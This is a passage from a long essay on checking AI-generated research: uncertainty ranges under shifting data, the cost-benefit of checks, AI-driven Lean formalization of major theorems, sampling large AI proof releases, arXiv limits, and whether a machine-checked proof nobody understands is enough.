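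Statisticians can adjust conformal prediction as conditions change. One way is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new cases. If a new hospital has twice the share of elderly patients, for example, errors on elderly patients count for more. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that such weights usually require knowing how the data differ. Another method widens the ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. Lee found that it restored the average success rate after a severe change, but made the answers much less informative. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports the same trade-off for a method that needs no outcomes from the new conditions. Retraining recovered 19 percentage points in Lee's study,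 though this could be partly chance.

### Enforcing the limits

Stating a result's limits does not help if users ignore them, which may happen when a prediction is copied from a report into a spreadsheet without them. Lean avoids this problem because a user cannot apply a theorem without proving its hypotheses. Developers of other software can do something similar by having the program check each input and return no number when the check fails. The OECD encourages developers to have their software automatically report how each substance relates to the applicability domain, and asks that others be able to verify this independently.

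Automatic enforcement works only for conditions that a program can measure. A program can reject a molecule that is too heavy, but it may be unable to detect that a hospital has changed how it measures blood pressure. Someone has to be responsible for reporting such changes.

### Cases outside the scope

A narrow scope can exclude the cases people care about. Regulators, for example, most need predictions for new kinds of chemicals, which are the most likely to be outside a model's domain.

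Abstention is still worthwhile if someone can handle the excluded cases. Suppose a system is right on 99% of the 900 cases within its scope and 60% of the 100 cases outside it. If it answers everything, it makes about 49 errors. If it declines the 100 outside cases, it makes about nine, and experts have 100 cases to handle instead of 1,000. Abstention doesn't help if no experts are available, or if the system was built to handle those 100 cases. Developers should therefore report what share and what kinds of cases a system declines, along with its accuracy on the rest.

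Refusals also differ in how they affect the user. When Yang's system declined three ill-posed problems, the scientists lost nothing, because no program could have answered them reliably. The two ambiguous requests needed only clearer wording. A chemical outside a model's domain needs a laboratory test, whose result can help developers extend the domain. Similarly, bending a few real 12-hole plates would show whether Park and Lee's model also holds for longer plates.

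## How much checking is worth its cost?

An engineer could bend every new bone plate and a mathematician could formalize every lemma, but each check takes time and money that could go to another one. A check is worth making if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, H is the harm that finding it would avoid, and C is the cost of the check, including the time people spend on false alarms.

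### A lemma used once and a lemma used 200 times

Suppose a lemma has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a specialist who checks it for six hours has an 80% chance of finding the error if there is one. If one paper uses the lemma and an error would mean 40 hours of rewriting for the paper's author, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 40 hours, or about 40 minutes. That is much less than the six hours the check takes, so the specialist should spend the time on something else.

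If 200 papers use the lemma and each would need 40 hours of rewriting, the harm is 8,000 hours and the check is worth 128 hours. A formal proof would find almost any error in the lemma, so it would be worth making even if it took nearly four weeks of full-time work.

Each further check is worth less than the one before. If a specialist finds nothing, the chance of an error falls from 2% to about 0.4%, and a second check of the same quality is worth about 26 hours. A third is worth about five hours but takes six. This assumes the specialists' mistakes are independent.

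The harm a check can prevent also depends on when it is done. Once half of the 200 papers are out, a check can prevent only half of the rewriting. People who use a lemma also often find its errors themselves, and then an early check saves only the work they would have wasted before noticing.

These inputs are usually guesses, so the rule is better for deciding what to check first than for setting an exact budget. Two formal proofs from September 2026 show how much it matters whether a result was in doubt before the check. Kevin Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and he wrote on Xena Project that mathematicians learned essentially nothing about the theorem from its formalization. OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations was new, and *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mostly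 incomprehensible. Readers had much more reason to doubt it, so the Lean check was worth far more.

### The falling cost of formal proof

In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took about a week of full-time work. Hales says his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. He says AI changed this in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, an AI system formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to guide it whenever it got stuck. Within a year, such systems were formalizing whole books and famous theorems with little help.

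| Project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 500,000 lines | About 20 work-years |
| Much of a topology textbook, January 2026 | 130,000 lines | Two weeks |
| Combinatorics textbook, March 2026 | 130,000 lines | One week |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 13 million lines | 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes result, September 2026 | A 166-page paper | 17 hours |

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, roughly estimates the time saved. If a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, formalizing the 166 pages by hand would take 132,800 hours, or more than 60 work-years, which is nearly four orders of magnitude longer than 17 hours. But the factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate compares hours of human work with elapsed hours, during which many computers may have been running at once.

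The saving in money is smaller and harder to measure. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 AI agents to formalize the combinatorics textbook, which has more than 500 pages. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, they estimate that running the agents cost as much as the salaries of a team of human experts, or somewhat less. By the 2005 rule, one person would have needed about ten years, so the agents saved a great deal of time but possibly little money. Buzzard has a £1 million grant for his five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than that in its 11 days.

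Smaller projects can be cheap. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes the formalization of seven research papers over six months with a commercial AI subscription that cost about $1,200 in total, or $170 per paper. At the company's prices per unit of text, the work would have cost an estimated $13,681, or about $1,950 per paper. This estimate better reflects the resources used, because a flat-rate subscription lets heavy users consume far more than they pay for. At those same prices, one paper would have cost $438 and another $2,481.

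### Costs that remain

Definitions still take expert work. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes converting one textbook into Lean, which took about six person-months of experts' time. The experts dealt with more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. One issue was in a rule that lets a logician prove something is true of every x by proving it for an arbitrary x, as long as the proof assumes nothing special about that x. The AI-written version left out this condition. Lean accepted the definition, but anyone who followed the rule could assume that x is even and conclude that every number is even.

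Formalizing a field's first paper may take much more work than formalizing its twentieth. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization. Much of the background theory was missing from Mathlib or used different conventions there, so the papers needed a separate foundation, which all 20 could share.

Somebody also has to read the formal statements. AI agents had finished their work on *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research in economics and computation, and Lean had accepted the proofs, but people had barely begun the "expensive" human work of comparing the formal statements with the papers. Learning to do this takes less time than many mathematicians may expect. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI systems had formalized his own papers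 correctly. An outsider would need longer to check the same statements, because Taylor already knew exactly what his theorems meant.

Computing power is a serious cost only for the largest projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Code that others can build on costs more than code that only has to pass a check. A team of mathematicians was already formalizing sphere packing in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written formalization. The team tried to clean up the company's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and wrote its own version with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues warn that spending millions of dollars on libraries that nobody uses would be a terrible waste. But even untidy code can be worth its cost for a new result that people doubt, because it settles whether the theorem is true.

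### Kontorovich's hundred papers

When formalization was still slow and expensive, Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagined an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day. Ninety-nine are correct and one contains an error, but nobody knows which one. He would not rely on such a system, because he would have to read all 100 papers to find the bad one and might still miss it. With human authors, readers can go by signs such as the quality of the writing and the handling of special cases, but these do little to distinguish between 100 papers that come from the same source.

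Kontorovich would much prefer a system that writes ten papers a year, each with a formal proof, if he could read the formal statements himself. He argues that making the first system more accurate would not change this, because any error rate above zero makes it unusable.

The argument for checking is strongest for work that combines many results. If 1% of papers contain errors, the chance that every paper a theorem relies on is right is about 90% with ten papers and about 37% with 100.

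That argument is much weaker for someone who needs only one of the papers, and who can check it and ignore the other 99. Partial checks also help. The AI reviewer in the earlier example, which caught 80% of wrong papers and falsely flagged 10% of correct ones, would pass about 89 of the 100 papers, and each of those would have about a 0.2% chance of being wrong. A theorem that relied on ten of them would then have about a 98% chance that all ten were right. Kontorovich accepts that the published literature may contain more errors than his imagined system would produce, and mathematicians still build on that literature. A collection of papers can therefore be useful even if some contain errors, though the errors make it riskier to use.

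Authors can also check parts of a paper before it is finished. According to Taylor, a long paper on partial differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can undermine the whole paper. He and his colleagues formalize some parts early as "checkpoints", which lets them take more risks in the rest.

With cheap formalization, people would no longer have to choose between many unchecked papers and a few checked ones. At the estimated $1,950 per paper, formalizing 100 papers a day would cost about $195,000 a day, which a large AI company could afford. Kontorovich anticipated this possibility. In 2025 he could not even state most of the theorems that interested him in Lean, and he feared that new mathematics would always grow faster than formal libraries unless AI sped up formalization.

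His condition about reading the statements is now the harder one to meet. If a specialist needs two hours to check each paper's formal statement, ten papers a year take 20 hours. At 100 papers a day, the checking takes 200 hours a day, which is full-time work for 25 specialists.

### Sampling a large release

Experts can estimate how many papers in a collection are wrong by checking a random sample. After the three withdrawals, 719 papers remained in OpenAI's October release. Suppose that experts draw 60 of them at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. If 5% of all the papers were wrong, the chance of this result would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The experts can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 5%, or some 36 papers. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of papers checked gives a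 quick estimate of the bound, in this case 3/60, or 5%.

The bound is slightly higher than necessary because it ignores that the experts never draw the same paper twice. An exact calculation gives 33 papers. Both figures are upper bounds, not estimates of how many papers are wrong. The true number could be zero, but a sample of 60 is too small to show that.

The bound also assumes that the experts notice every error in the papers they read. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to about 6%, or some 45 papers. Lowering it to 1% would require a sample of about 220 papers with no errors found, even if the experts missed nothing. If a specialist needs 40 hours per paper, which is a guess, the sample of 60 takes 2,400 hours. Checking all 719 would take more than 14 work-years.

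The experts have to choose the papers at random, because the shortest papers, or those in fields they know well, might have a very different error rate from the rest. But random sampling is a poor way to find the most harmful errors. If one of the 719 papers supports 100 others, a random sample of 60 has only an 8% chance of including it. Under the rule for a single check, the experts should read that paper first, because an error in it would do the most harm. But if they read only the 60 most heavily used papers and find no errors, they learn little about the other 659, which may have had less careful authors or fewer readers.

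A review can combine the two methods. The experts could read the 20 papers with the most dependents, then draw 40 at random from the other 699. If they found no errors in those 40, the upper bound on the error rate in that group would be 7.5%, or about 52 papers. The bound on the overall rate would be looser, but the experts would have checked the papers where an error would matter most.

### The shortage of experts' time

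The 2,400 hours would have to come from people who already have too much to check. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checks that AI-generated work still needs before anyone can rely on it. The debt grows when researchers build on an AI-generated claim before examining its assumptions and evidence.

The best recent evidence comes from a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* gives these further results:

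- About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.
- 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.
- Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, so checking uses up a real part of the gain, but most of these scientists still save time overall. The figures leave out the time referees and readers later spend on the same work. The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI, and many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which sells AI systems. The survey also measures a shortage of laboratory capacity as much as a shortage of reviewers. To check a prediction of what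 a protein does, a scientist has to make the protein and test it, and extra readers cannot replace that experiment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly contrasts mathematics, where formal languages such as Lean have removed a major bottleneck, with other sciences, which still have to find ways to make checking cheaper.

Rising submissions are straining arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions but do not referee them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while the site improves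 its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have risen further without the limit. But the limit is easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can have different members submit.

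### Who should pay

A producer deciding whether to check a result will usually consider only the harm an error would do to itself. If an error in the lemma that 200 papers use would waste 40 hours of the producer's time and 8,000 hours of everyone else's, the producer has no reason of its own to do the six-hour check, even though the check is worth 128 hours to mathematicians as a whole. Nie and colleagues cite Cohn's warning that people who generate AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly push a lot of work onto other researchers.

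**AI companies.** This is a strong argument for making companies pay for any check that only has to happen once. If 50 readers each spend ten hours on the same proof, they spend 500 hours between them, while one formal proof serves them all. Companies also control how many bad results reach reviewers. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of papers that an expert has to read for each valid one found. In terms of misses and false alarms, it is

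1 + (1 − v) × m / (v × (1 − f))

where v is the share of papers that are valid, m is the share of wrong papers that an automatic filter misses, and f is the share of valid papers that it rejects. With a filter that misses 38% of the wrong papers and rejects 5% of the valid ones, the expert reads about 4.6 papers for each valid one if v is 10%, but about 41 if v is 1%. With no filter at all, a company that raised the valid share to 50% would cut the number to two. Better selection before release can therefore save experts more time than a good filter afterwards.

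The main objection is that a company choosing its own reviewers may choose lenient ones. This matters little for checking a Lean proof, which anyone can recheck, but a lot for judging whether the proof's definitions are right. Avigad and colleagues want AI companies and the research community to work together. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function because other mathematicians understood the results and built on them.

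Some formal checks are now practical for individual authors. Taylor and his collaborators formalized two of their papers within a month, and more than a dozen colleagues in his field have since done the same. Authors know what their statements should mean, so they can check them with less effort than anyone else. But requiring a formal proof for every paper would shut out people who can't pay for a strong AI model and people in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions.

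The arXiv limit also burdens authors, by making them wait instead of charging them money. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the amount of science on record to the hours that volunteers have available. Even rejected submissions count towards the limit of two. The limit also applies regardless of quality, so a researcher with three carefully checked papers has to hold one back, while someone with two careless ones can submit both. Letting authors submit more if they supplied a formal proof or a complete record of their experiments would reward checking, but moderators would need a reliable way to verify those materials.

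**Journals and funders.** Journals can appoint reviewers who don't depend on the author or on an AI company. Buzzard expects formalization to make reviewing far less painful, because software will point out incomplete arguments. Referees could then spend their time on the statements and on whether a result is interesting. However, journals can review only what authors send them, and OpenAI published its manuscripts in its own repository. Someone else has to pay for independent review of such releases, and public research funders are the most obvious candidates. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

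Users of a result know best how serious an error would be for them. An engineer who uses a formula in a bridge design should check it more thoroughly than a student who cites it in an essay, and only the engineer can confirm that the bridge meets the formula's assumptions. But if every check were left to users, they would repeat each other's work, or each would wait for someone else to do it. They can avoid some of this by publishing their checks, including those that found no errors.

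## Is a checked proof that nobody understands enough?

An engineer who only needs a theorem to be true can rely on someone else's published check. Mathematicians often also want a proof to show them why the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis within a day, before anyone, including the mathematician who released the proof, had mastered the argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

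### The case for relying on the check

Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization. A formal proof provides that reliability whether or not anyone has read it. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, and a mathematician can cite any of them without working through its proof.

Unread proofs can be useful in the same way. Many results in number theory have been proved only by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true. One of them concerns li(x), a standard estimate of how many primes lie below x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than √x × ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For x = 10³⁰, that is an error of at most one part in about five trillion. A proof of the hypothesis would establish this bound, and people could use the bound without understanding the proof.

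sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, argues that separating a statement's validity from anyone's understanding of it is the whole purpose of a formal system. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that mathematicians have officially accepted this for a century. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A Lean proof comes much closer to this definition than a journal article does.

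### Friedman's objection

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, also believes results that Lean has checked, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets it in three, and the failed attempt convinces them. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who accepts nothing unless compelled. Lean automates the skeptic's side of that dialogue. A reader who sees only Lean's verdict misses the attempt at refutation, which is how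 mathematicians correct and sharpen their intuitions.

### Proof as a source of understanding

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that theorems gain credence through a social process in which mathematicians read a proof, criticise it, simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. The three concluded that formal verification could never play this role for programs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's October release. They say that an unreadable machine-checked proof gives a reader a single bit of information, which is whether the proof was verified.

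Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that a good human proof, besides being correct, explains why the argument works, which steps matter most and whether the method might extend to other problems. An AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce what they call an "odorless" proof, which passes every check but gives little insight. They mention the solutions that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found to olympiad problems in 2024, which were correct but contained redundant and inexplicable steps.

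An unexplained result can also discourage people from explaining it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, after he had left academia. He never wrote out the proof and hoped that a younger mathematician would. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write the proof.

The lack of understanding may be temporary. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that defining the right concepts and removing repetition may turn an opaque proof into a shorter, equivalent one that is easier to follow. The Riemann proof shrank from 17 million lines to about 76,000 in five days. At a minute per line, reading the first version full-time would take about 145 years, and the second about eight months.

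Shorter code still needs an explanation. Fukui describes a 265-page guide that reduces the proof's central inequality to 13 hypotheses, which the guide does not prove. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals include writing a human-readable proof.

### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians had a similar dispute about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to a finite set of cases and used a computer to check them, which nobody could have done by hand. Many people asked whether they could trust the program. Georges Gonthier answered them in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq.

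The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy reflected a continuing desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about its correctness (quoted in Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*). Gonthier's work could not satisfy that desire.

The Kepler conjecture followed a similar course. Hales started his formal proof in 2003, while the referees were stuck. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the original proof in 2005 with the referees' reservation, and the formal proof was complete in 2014. Klowden and Tao add that mathematicians developed new standards for such work, under which authors now provide code that others can run, separate the computations from the conceptual argument, and supply extra data for cross-checks.

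A formal check settled whether both theorems were true, as Hales would expect. But Appel, Haken and Hales had devised their own strategies, could explain them, and used computers to work through the cases. Neither episode shows that mathematicians will be satisfied with a proof whose strategy nobody can explain.

### What it takes to know a theorem

If knowing a theorem requires following its proof, mathematicians know far fewer theorems than they use. Fukui notes that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and that no referee read all of it. By Friedman's standard, most people who cite the classification believe it without knowing it. Friedman and Hales could therefore agree to use a checked theorem but disagree about whether they know it.

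People disagree about what remains to be done after a proof has been checked. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Terence Tao in which an AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would welcome it, and they are right, because the patient needs the treatment to work. A researcher who wants to adapt it to another cancer also needs to know why it works. Similarly, a checked proof can be enough for someone applying a theorem but not for someone who wants to extend it.

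### Relying on software and relying on colleagues

Mathematicians also rely on authority when they trust each other's proofs. Fukui reports that Vladimir Voevodsky found, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. The mistake had survived because mathematicians rarely check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every author's proof, and anyone can rerun the check.

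DeMillo and Lipton answer that software only hides the chain of trust, because a user has to rely on the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. The soundness bugs of 2026 support this argument, but DeMillo and Lipton overstate it. They include in the chain the language model that wrote the proof, although the kernel's result does not depend on the model. They also attribute nanoda's acceptance of the false Collatz disproof to shared blind spots, but the disproof got past the two checkers through unrelated bugs.

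Unlike a proof assistant's kernel, a colleague can answer a reader's questions about what a step is for. Questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Errors that understanding finds

People have to understand the mathematics to find a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. Fukui reports that Buzzard and a colleague noticed that an early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false if Lean's arbitrary value for the zeta function at 1 had been zero.

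DeMillo and Lipton make a similar point using Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and flat faces (F) of a solid. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. The example also favours formal proof, because a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of the formula for all solids, though someone would still have had to find the right definition of those it covers.

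Understanding also helps people repair a proof. Klowden and Tao argue that when a proof has a clear strategy, a wrong sign is more likely to be a local mistake that someone can fix.

Formalization can expose errors that readers miss. Fukui explains that his failed proof about magic squares relied on certain polynomials not being squares, when it needed their values never to be squares. For example, the polynomial t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number.

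### What each side would accept as evidence

For someone who wants only reliability, the best evidence is that experts have vetted the statement and several independent kernels accept its proof. If all the kernels accepted a proof of a false statement, that would be strong evidence against relying on such checks. More kernels would not satisfy Friedman, who wants to study the argument himself.

DeMillo and Lipton propose a public test in which an AI company would choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the company would not have to persuade a referee. The test would show whether anyone understands the proof, but it is a poor test of correctness, because a speaker could fail to defend a correct proof they had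 not mastered or persuade the audience to accept a proof with a subtle mistake.

They also predicted that formal provers would always report failure for truly interesting theorems. Lean had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis two days after the date on their paper.

Their complaint about understanding doesn't depend on that prediction. The best evidence on it will be whether mathematicians can use methods from the Riemann proof on other problems.

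### The Leiden Declaration and the protests

A working group that grew out of a 2025 conference at Leiden University published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on June 2. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. Its main recommendations on proofs are:

- Authors should disclose the automated tools they used.
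- Human authors alone are responsible for correctness and for citing earlier work, and AI systems should not receive credit as authors.
- Mathematical organisations should set standards for automated results, which might include a human description of the central arguments and formal verification "when appropriate".
- Results should still appear in peer-reviewed publications, which press releases and blog posts cannot replace.

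OpenAI's October papers name only the company as author, so they do not identify a responsible person. The Riemann release named a person but had no full human description of the argument. The Mathlib Initiative endorsed both the declaration and the Riemann certification. These endorsements are compatible because a group can accept that a theorem is true and still ask for an explanation.

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration protesting a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). They argued, among other things, that companies often announce solutions too hastily to describe them properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that AI-generated ideas need mathematicians to develop them and pass them on (Сизов, 2026, *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*).

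After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a campaign group, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In its statement of October 7, AHM (2026) said the company had ignored the central advice of the advisory group it cited, which was not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. More than a thousand mathematicians have pledged not to work for AI companies and to avoid using their models in research, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. Most of these objections would remain even if every proof were correct.

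### A higher standard for AI-written proofs

In 2025, the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed that AI-generated text should count as a proof only if it comes with both a readable account and a formal proof. Buzzard, Rute and colleagues (2025) debated the idea in an online thread, *Discussion*. Timothy Chow's first reaction was that this would be a double standard, because a properly vetted argument is equally good wherever it came from.

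He also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between human and AI-generated proofs. He had served on a committee that gave a prize to a proof relying on a notebook for the commercial program Mathematica, and that proof was not entirely either. He expected most people to lie about AI help if admitting it meant months of formalization. Jason Rute had met a mathematician who feared being looked down on and so hid that a language model had supplied a key idea for his thesis.

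Riehl replied that the higher standard for AI-written proofs was deliberate, because human proofs have more evidence behind them than appears on the page. Mathematicians can often supply the missing arguments, and even when a written proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true. Chow came to think that a double standard might be useful, since mathematicians who dislike AI-written proofs might start to value proof assistants.

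Riehl's argument is convincing for a proof that nobody can explain, but much weaker when an author found a lemma with AI, understands it and can answer questions about it. A fairer rule would require a formal proof whenever no named author can explain and defend the argument, whether or not AI was involved. Authors would then have less reason to hide their use of AI.
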